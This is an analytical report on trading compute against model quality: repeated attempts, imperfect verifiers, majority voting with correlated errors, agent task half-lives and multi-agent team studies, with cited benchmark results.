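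Each attempt was limited to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, 10 million on the other three main benchmarks, 50 million on the cybersecurity puzzles and 100 million on the simulated attack. When the text grew too long for the model to handle, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also keep working after submitting an answer, up to 999 times, but the researchers ended the attempt early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, it received feedback on whether each submission was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

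Longer attempts helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Raising the limit on FrontierMath from the usual million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, and raising it on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9. The gains were only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, although the usual limits on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already high. On the cybersecurity puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit. In the simulated attack, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress well before the end, and the researchers think it had reached the limit of its ability.

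McFadyen and colleagues then asked what had changed between older and newer models, and separated three kinds of improvement:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, a rule that excludes single lucky successes.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens it writes before solving a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks.

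Reach grew with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The growth was largest on FrontierMath and the cybersecurity puzzles, where it came mainly from harder tasks. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

If newer models were only more reliable, an owner of older models could catch up by trying more often. A gain in reach is harder to make up for with extra copies. But the definition of reach is strict, so an older model might solve some tasks counted as outside its reach once in every twenty attempts, and twenty copies could often solve those.

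Comparing results with and without feedback shows how much a verifier helps while a model is still working. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right and by 9.3 when they weren't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, so the figures with and without feedback both assume that someone can pick out the correct submission afterwards.

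To compare one long attempt with several shorter ones, McFadyen and colleagues gave a fixed token limit to a single attempt or divided it among two, five or ten separate attempts. The table gives the average success rates of the six models at the full limit, and the smallest total limit at which ten short attempts did better than one long one.

| Benchmark | Total token limit | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts do better from |
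|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget started to help at small budgets on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where a model answers from what it knows, without tools. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to explore files, run programs and build on the results, so an attempt with too few tokens ends before it makes useful progress. At a total of 2 million tokens, one long attempt beat ten short ones on all three. A side with ten times the compute can avoid this tradeoff by running ten attempts with the full budget for each.

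Some of these differences are uncertain. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so the rise from 0.625 to 0.653 amounts to a third of a problem. The budgets were also upper limits on tokens, and many single attempts ended long before reaching them. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Ten attempts may therefore do better partly because they use tokens that the single attempt left unused. This means the comparison is not quite at equal compute, although a fresh start is useful to a model that is stuck.

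Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, most clearly on TerminalBench and least clearly on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. With only six models per benchmark, the trend is only suggestive. It fits the gains in reliability, since further attempts add little when a model usually succeeds the first time. If the trend continues, the owner of a leading model will get less from running many short attempts at the same task, and will do better to give extra copies different tasks.

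The experiment divided each model's budget among its own attempts, so it doesn't show whether ten attempts by Opus 4 would match one by Opus 4.6 at the same cost. That comparison is closer to the choice facing a side with more chips and a weaker model.

### Small and large models at equal cost

Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal compute, measured in total arithmetic operations. The small model can make roughly nine attempts for each one by the large model. It had higher coverage at every compute budget on two sets of mathematical word problems and one of formal proofs, but the large model almost always had higher coverage on competitive programming. The models came from the same family and the ratio of compute per attempt was the same throughout, so which model did better depended on the task.

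Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found a result less favourable to small models in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The 70B model answered each question once, reasoning step by step, and got 64.3% right. The 8B model used four methods that take extra compute: voting among several answers, revising its own answer, debating with other copies, and combining proposals from several copies over several rounds. It scored below 53% with every method, even when it used more compute than the 70B model. At equal compute, its best result was about 13% less accurate than the 70B model's.

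Mixing the two models showed that the weakness was in the 8B model's proposals, and that the 70B model could not recover good reasoning missing from them. Accuracy was 69.6% when five 70B copies made the proposals and an 8B model combined them, but 52.9% when 8B copies made the proposals and the 70B model combined them.

This tested small models without a perfect verifier, since the copies had to settle on one answer by voting or combining their proposals. With a perfect verifier, a model could have tried each option until one was right, which would have made the test meaningless. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. The result is therefore consistent with the high coverage that Brown and colleagues found for small models on mathematics, but it shows that the advantage may disappear when nobody can check the answers.

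Wunderlich and colleagues used quantised versions of both models, which store each weight in four bits to save memory but lose some precision. They warn that this may have harmed the 8B model more than the 70B one. They also cite a contrary result from Jin and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that small models using techniques such as majority voting can outperform much larger ones. The results may differ because the teams chose different models and tasks or measured compute differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, including the time to move weights from memory, and they cite earlier work which found that counting operations alone overstates the case for small models.

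In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026) set a time limit instead. They compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model, on filling in missing code. The 32B version ran on four graphics chips and wrote one completion. Within the time that took, the 7B version, running on a single chip, wrote seven completions in Python or six in C#, then chose the one to which it had assigned the highest probability. They scored each result by how closely its text resembled the original code.

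In Python, the small model scored higher in all ten groups of 150 tasks, with a statistically significant average gain of about 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original code. In C#, it was ahead in six groups, level in two and behind in two, and the overall difference was not significant. Its scores would have been higher with a selection method that always picked the completion closest to the original. However, textual similarity is a weak measure of quality, because code can resemble the original and fail to run, or look quite different and work.

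The hardware comparison probably overstates the small model's advantage as well. Seven completions by a 7B model take about one and a half times as much arithmetic as one of the same length by a 32B model, yet the seven took no longer on one chip than the large model's single completion took on four. Those four chips must have been idle much of the time, so batching would shrink the small model's hardware advantage.

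## Choosing the right answer from many

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but the success is useful only if someone can pick it out from the failures. Most verifiers reject some right answers, which makes extra attempts necessary, and accept some wrong ones, which are called false positives. Running more copies produces more false positives along with more right answers.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

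Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. A weak model that is right 2% of the time makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 20 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. If a strong model is right half the time and also makes 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right.

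If *p* is the model's chance of being right and *f* is the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p))

The share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the weak model would get 200 right answers and 490 wrong ones past the verifier, so the share would still be 29%. For the weak model's accepted answers to be as reliable as the strong model's, the verifier would have to accept about 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

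Whether 29% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the operator uses every accepted answer without further checks, the weak model is worth using only when the loss from a wrong answer is less than about 0.4 times the gain from a right one. For the strong model, the limit is 20 times the gain. A bad suggestion for a search term does almost no harm, but a faulty change to a payment system can lose far more money than a working one earns.

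Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem in models of that period. They had each model attempt short programming tasks many times (usually at least 200 per task on their main benchmark) and used the benchmark's own limited tests as the verifier. Then they ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed these tests more often. In many cases, they were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so the weak model could not have caught up no matter how much compute it used.

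Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that is usually wrong produces more wrong answers for the verifier to accept by mistake. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

They also found that extra attempts can do harm. The formula describes a single task, but real workloads mix easy and hard ones. The tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard, so answers accepted late are more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated compute as free, and for some weak models it was zero. Newer models would do better on these tasks, but the same limit applies to any task a model rarely gets right.

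### Majority voting

An operator without a verifier can take the answer that most copies give. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, one of them right, where members vote independently and each has the same chance of being right. Adding members makes the majority more reliable, approaching certainty, if that chance is above one half, and less reliable if it is below.

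If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Voting therefore turns a 15-point difference in voter accuracy into a difference of about 82 points in majority accuracy.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes, because it only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. This often happens in mathematics, where wrong answers are spread across many values. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the smallest model got 44.1% right with one attempt and 55.8% when the most common answer from 16 attempts was used.

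His results also allow a comparison between many votes by a small model and one attempt by the next size up.

| Benchmark | Smaller model, 16 votes | Larger model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.5B: 80.9% | 3B: 84.4% |
| GSM8K | 3B: 89.0% | 7B: 90.1% |
| MATH-500 | 1.5B: 55.8% | 3B: 55.7% |
| MATH-500 | 3B: 69.3% | 7B: 67.9% |

With sixteen votes, the smaller model matched the larger one on MATH-500 and fell slightly short on GSM8K, though differences of a point or two mean little with 150 questions. A side with plenty of chips and no verifier can make up for one step in model size this way, but the votes took roughly seven or eight times as much arithmetic as the larger model's single attempt.

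The gains from voting level off because the copies share the same weights. On any one question, more votes give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Take a model that answers two-option questions and is right 60% of the time on average. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, 101 votes raise its score to 98%. But suppose it is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest. The average is still 60%, and so is the score after 101 votes, since the majority answer is almost always right on the first group and wrong on the second.

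### Errors that voters share

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation. It is 0 if one voter's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always make mistakes together. A formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts *N* voters with an average pairwise correlation *ρ* into the number of independent voters whose average would be equally precise:

effective voters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

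With a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.3, either 100 or 1,000 voters carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the random variation in the average vote shrinks towards a fixed level above zero. If the 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time had a correlation of 0.3, their majority would be right only about 64% of the time, compared with 98% if they were independent.

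*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how often up to 30 copies of one model gave the same answer. Before the copies saw one another's work, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on mathematics problems with open numerical answers, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. These figures include agreement on right answers, so they are not error correlations. But when the paper scored answers as right or wrong, the number of effective voters levelled off in every setting tested.

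Mixing models from different developers helps somewhat. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in equal numbers and had them debate. In their fitted curves, the number of effectively different answers levels off at about 1.9 for the multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.2 for Qwen alone, and at 2.9 for the mathematics problems, compared with 1.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured error correlations among nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent voters, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6.

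Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been right 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered little of the shortfall. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

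Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. Some questions were ambiguous, so a model could differ from the majority view without being clearly wrong. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters.

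A much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in factual questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

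Mistakes in a test can inflate such figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large benchmark that all 37 models got wrong. On a few of these, all or nearly all of the models chose the same answer. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test, so the models may have been right. Such flaws would explain some shared errors but probably not most, since the pattern also appears in Kohli's work with answers drawn from 100 people.

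### Counting, choosing and revising at equal cost

An operator can have the model criticise and rewrite its answer, or have several copies debate, instead of voting. Studies often report that these methods beat a single attempt, but the methods use many more tokens. In July 2026 Mirzaei compared them with voting at the same number of generated tokens.

Mirzaei tested four families of methods besides ordinary step-by-step answers and answers that follow a plan. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model reviews its answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. Mirzaei also tested a version that always tries again. In best-of-N, the model writes eight answers and picks one. In debate, which he ran only on the 1.5B and 3B models, three copies of the model read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote.

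No method reliably beat repeated attempts with a vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, a method did reliably worse, though only two of those results remained significant under a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own work. Self-Refine trailed voting by 3.6 to 6.3 points across the six combinations of model and benchmark. Debate trailed by 2.3 to 5.6 points in its four combinations, but none of those differences was statistically significant once Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods at once.

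Best-of-N gives the cleanest comparison because Mirzaei could take the same eight answers and pick the most common one instead of letting the model choose. Picking the most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the 1.5B model and by 5.3 and 17.3 points for the 3B model. At 7B, the advantage fell to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The larger model mostly agreed with the majority rather than becoming good at overruling it. When the two differed and one was right, it was usually the majority.

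In one check on the 7B model, however, best-of-N beat voting by 2.7 points with equal compute. The check covered only the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished within the length limit, which leaves out many of the longer and harder ones. The result is inconclusive, but best-of-N might overtake voting in larger models.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a second and third look at their mathematics problems raised accuracy from 10% to between 26% and 28%. Copies that reread only their own answers gained about as much as copies that debated, so the benefit seems to come from reconsidering the question rather than from reading other copies' answers. This doesn't contradict Mirzaei's finding that fresh attempts are a better use of the same tokens, because Bertalanič and Fortuna made their comparison with a single round of answers.

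Both results come mostly from small models and from questions with short answers. Voting requires a program to tell which answers match, so it doesn't work for essays or battle plans. Mirzaei notes that self-criticism may well be the better choice for open-ended work.

### Small models as judges

A side with more compute than model quality might use small models as verifiers too. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best, Phi-4, was correct 89.55% of the time, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters reached 88.22%. However, each model was given the reference answer, so the test measured how well the models compare two answers. An operator working on an unsolved problem has no reference answer to give them.

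Even that accuracy is too low when right answers are rare. Suppose a judge misjudges 10.45% of right answers and 10.45% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 2% of its attempts, only about 15% of the answers the judge accepts will be right.

Adding judges hardly helped. Laddha and colleagues formed juries of three from the five best models, and majority voting added 0.06 points. Debate between judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. Judging open-ended conversations seems to need a different ability. When the task was to match two very large models' scores for conversations, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, with a correlation of 0.21, and the best small judge reached only 0.57.

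Shared errors make it even harder to choose the right answer when there is no reference answer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A side whose best model is weak therefore has weak judges, which will tend to accept the errors that copies of its model make most often.

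### How cheaply different work can be checked

The value of extra copies depends heavily on the kind of work, because the cost and accuracy of checking vary so much.

| Kind of work | How people check it | What checking costs | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program verifies each step | Computing time | A theorem that doesn't say what its author meant |
| Code with tests | The tests run automatically | Computing time, plus the work of writing tests | Faults that no test exercises |
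| Reported software flaw | Someone reproduces the fault and judges whether it is dangerous | Computing time and expert time | Whether an attacker could really use it |
| Intelligence assessment | Analysts compare it with other sources | A lot of expert time | Errors that the sources share |
| Strategy | Experts argue about it, then events unfold | Expert time, and often years of waiting | What would have happened under another plan |

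Using many small models works best for formal proofs, because a proof checker in principle has no false positives, so the operator needs no human to find the right answer. Code is less favourable because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, though the operator can use compute to run more tests. Software flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm. A crash is easy to reproduce, but checking a report that an attacker could bypass a login rule may require an engineer to understand the whole system.

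An intelligence assessment may not be confirmed or refuted for months, if ever. An analyst who reads fifty assessments of a rival's intentions can discard the ones that contradict known facts, but several incompatible ones will usually remain. Strategies are even harder to judge, because a government can try a plan only once, under conditions that won't recur, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Running more copies of a model can produce options that nobody had considered, but someone still has to choose one, and a vote among the copies mostly shows which plan the model tends to pick.

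### Human review as the limit

When only people can make the final check, their time limits how many answers a side can use. Suppose ten engineers can each review 20 reports a day, or 200 in total, and the verifier from the first example filters the reports beforehand. The weak model needs about 2,900 attempts to produce 200 reports that pass the filter, and the engineers find 58 right answers among them. The strong model needs about 380 attempts, and the engineers find 190. With ten times as many chips, both sides would have more reports waiting for review but no more confirmed answers. The side with the weak model would need more than three times as many engineers to confirm as many right answers as the other side.

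Compute still matters while the reviewers have time to spare. If the side with the strong model has enough compute for only 100 attempts a day, it gets 50 right answers, slightly fewer than the 58 that the weak side gets from 2,900 attempts.

The side with more compute can also use it to reduce the engineers' work. If it adds a second verifier that also lets through 5% of wrong answers, and the two make mistakes independently, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. About 89% of the weak model's accepted answers are then right, and the engineers confirm 178 a day. The model has to make about 8,900 attempts to supply them, so in this case extra compute does replace reviewers. But if the second verifier passes the same wrong answers as the first, the engineers are back to confirming 58 a day. The evidence on shared errors suggests that a second language model, even one from another developer,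 is a poor choice. Running the program or reproducing the reported fault is more likely to catch errors that a model misses.

Without an automatic filter, the engineers would have to read the answers themselves, and in 200 from each model they would find 4 right ones from the weak model and 100 from the strong one. Intelligence and strategy work is closer to this situation, and its reviewers may not recognise the right answer when they read it.

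## Long tasks and teams of agents

When a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, one early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it, so two models that differ only slightly on each step may differ greatly in how often they finish the task. Extra copies of the weaker model can make up for its lower completion rate with little extra compute if the operator can split the task into parts and check each one, but not every task allows that.

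### The half-life of an agent

METR, a research organisation, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. He supposed that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, counting minutes by the time a person would need. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms also decay at a constant hazard rate, so the 50% horizon works like a half-life. For a model with half-life *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *T* is:

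success = 2^(−T ÷ h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because doubling the length squares the probability. Under this model, an agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

Suppose a strong model has a half-life of 8 hours and a weak one has a half-life of 2 hours. The break-even formula for repeated attempts gives the number of tries the weak model needs to match one by the strong model:

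| Task length | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds | Weak attempts to match one strong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 6.25% | 11 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 0.39% | 74 |
| 32 hours | 6.25% | 0.0015% | 4,230 |

For long tasks, the last column is roughly 2^(*T* × (1/2 − 1/8)), so it doubles with every 2.7 hours of task length. A side can keep up on 16-hour tasks if it makes 74 attempts for each one its rival makes. With ten times more compute, it could keep up only on tasks of up to about 25 hours, and it would also need a verifier good enough to find one success among hundreds of failures.

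### Does the risk stay constant?

Ord presented the model as a rough starting point. It fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter, but some details didn't match. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80% success were a quarter to a sixth as long as those at 50%, whereas a constant risk implies about a third. People also did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

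In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk rise or fall:

success = 2^(−(T ÷ h)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. With κ at 0.6, the weak model in the example would need only about 3 attempts to match one strong attempt on the 8-hour task, 5 on the 16-hour task and 9 on the 32-hour task.

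Those figures, which would favor the side with more compute, assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. If some are much harder than others, the few long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy ones. The average success rate then falls slowly with length, even if the risk of failure is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that these two explanations can't be told apart from METR's curves, and looked for evidence in repeated runs instead. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs at the same task will usually both succeed or both fail.

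Zhao found no clear sign that the risk fell during a task for any model. For the five frontier models in METR's older data release, the runs suggested that it rose. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's results rest on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that repeated runs at a task are independent. A rising risk could mean that errors compound, or just that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

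The uncertainty greatly affects how much extra copies help. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, whereas about 60% would have if the runs had been independent. A weak model that fails a long task once will therefore probably fail it again, and 3, 5 and 9 attempts are likely to be too few. The figures of 11, 74 and 4,230 are better treated as an illustration of how fast the compute needed can grow than as a forecast for any two real models.

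### Checking and retrying each stage

The weak model does much better if a verifier can check its work along the way. Suppose the 8-hour task divides into four 2-hour stages, and the agent can redo a failed stage without losing the earlier ones. The weak model has a 50% chance at each stage, so it needs two tries per stage on average, or about 8 stage attempts in total. That is 16 hours of work, again in human time. Eleven attempts at the whole task would take 88 hours and have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success.

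With a constant risk and a perfect verifier, the average amount of work is:

work = T × 2^(s ÷ h)

Here *s* is the length of a stage. The strong model also benefits from the checks, and needs about 9.5 hours of work for the 8-hour task. The weak model therefore does about 1.7 times as much work as the strong one. This ratio is the same for a 32-hour or 320-hour task, whereas without checks it would grow exponentially with the length of the task. With checks, the weak model is cheaper at any task length if an hour of its work costs less than about 60% as much as an hour of the strong model's.

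A side with plenty of chips can also have several copies attempt each stage at once. With ten weak copies per stage, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, and all four stages succeed 99.6% of the time. This uses 80 hours of work, slightly less than the eleven whole attempts, and the task takes no longer than running the four stages once.

The calculation still holds up fairly well if the risk of failure falls during a task, as Ord now thinks. Starting afresh at each stage then loses some of the benefit of getting past the risky beginning. But with κ at 0.6, the weak model would still need 39 hours' worth of work on average if it repeated the whole 8-hour task until it succeeded, compared with 16 hours when it works in stages.

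Imperfect checks do more damage. If the verifier accepts every good stage and 5% of bad ones, 82% of the weak model's finished 8-hour tasks are free of errors, compared with 96% of the strong model's. For 32-hour tasks with sixteen stages, the figures are 46% and 86%. Some mistakes also show up only later, such as a poor choice of database that may pass every test in the first week of a software project but make the last feature impossible to build. And if the weak model can't complete one of the stages, the project stops there, no matter how many copies try.

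### Limits on dividing the work

Stages that depend on one another have to happen in order, which limits how much faster a job gets with more copies. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction *d* of a job can be divided among *N* copies and the rest can't, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − d) + d ÷ N)

When 90% of a job can be divided, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast. If only half can be divided, the limit is twice as fast. A model that does every step twice as quickly halves the time for the whole job, including the part that can't be divided. These limits on adding copies follow from Amdahl's law, which applies to finishing one job sooner. Copies working on separate jobs don't have to wait for one another, and Heim's virtual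 employees mostly work this way.

Copies that share a job also have to keep one another informed. Ten copies form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so communication can grow much faster than the team. Fred Brooks made this point about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of agents that built web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight, then more as it grew further, which suggests that larger teams spent more of their compute on coordination. This doesn't mean that teams of eight built the best applications.

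Parallel researchers also duplicate each other's work. Economists often assume that *N* researchers produce *N*^λ times as much as one, where λ is between 0 and 1, as Charles Jones did in a 1995 model of economic growth. If λ is 0.5, ten times the copies produce 3.2 times the output, and a hundred times the copies produce ten times the output. A rival with a tenth as many copies could then keep up if each of them were 3.2 times as productive. Output keeps growing with the number of copies, unlike the speed-up in Amdahl's law, but the gain depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.8, ten times the copies produce 6.3 times the output.

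### Anthropic's research team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a team of agents that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

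This question suits a team unusually well, since an agent can look up one company's board without knowing another's. The team also seems to have had more compute. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. The post doesn't describe a comparison at equal budgets, so some of the 90.2% gain may come from the extra tokens rather than from how the agents worked together.

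Anthropic's own analysis supports that reading. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. But upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, so the new model mattered more than a twofold advantage in compute on this kind of work. A tenfold advantage might have reversed the result, though Anthropic doesn't report testing one.

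Dividing the work among agents also caused problems. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for simple questions, or had subagents that distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave vague instructions to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. More detailed instructions reduced the duplication. The lead agent also had to wait for the slowest subagent before continuing. Even so, running three to five subagents in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Anthropic thought coding had fewer tasks that could run in parallel, because fewer of its parts are independent.

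### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

A study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave teams and single agents the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually of three working agents:

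- Independent agents worked separately, and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked the results.
- Decentralised teams debated among themselves.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to one another.

The results below are averages across models, and the last column shows the range across the four kinds of team.

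| Task | Single agent's success rate | Teams' relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, so with equal budgets, teams did no better than single agents overall. Task structure explains much of the difference between the two extremes. In the financial work, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In Minecraft, a player has to find a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item, in that order. A single agent could do this in three turns. Centralised teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory,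 which every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams helped less when a single agent already did well, and added little once it succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On web research, teams therefore narrowed the gaps between newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%, but the best team for each scored between 48% and 50%. A side with somewhat weaker agents might therefore catch up by organising them well. These team scores are slightly inflated, though, because each is the best of four team structures, chosen after the test.

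Larger teams had to communicate more. The number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling the team roughly tripled the turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

The budgets were small, averaging about 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed millions. Dividing so few tokens among several agents leaves each with very few to work with. Giving every agent the full budget would remove some of the disadvantage, but the steps would still have to be done in order. The software and command-line tests also covered only 20 tasks each, so the smaller differences there mean little.

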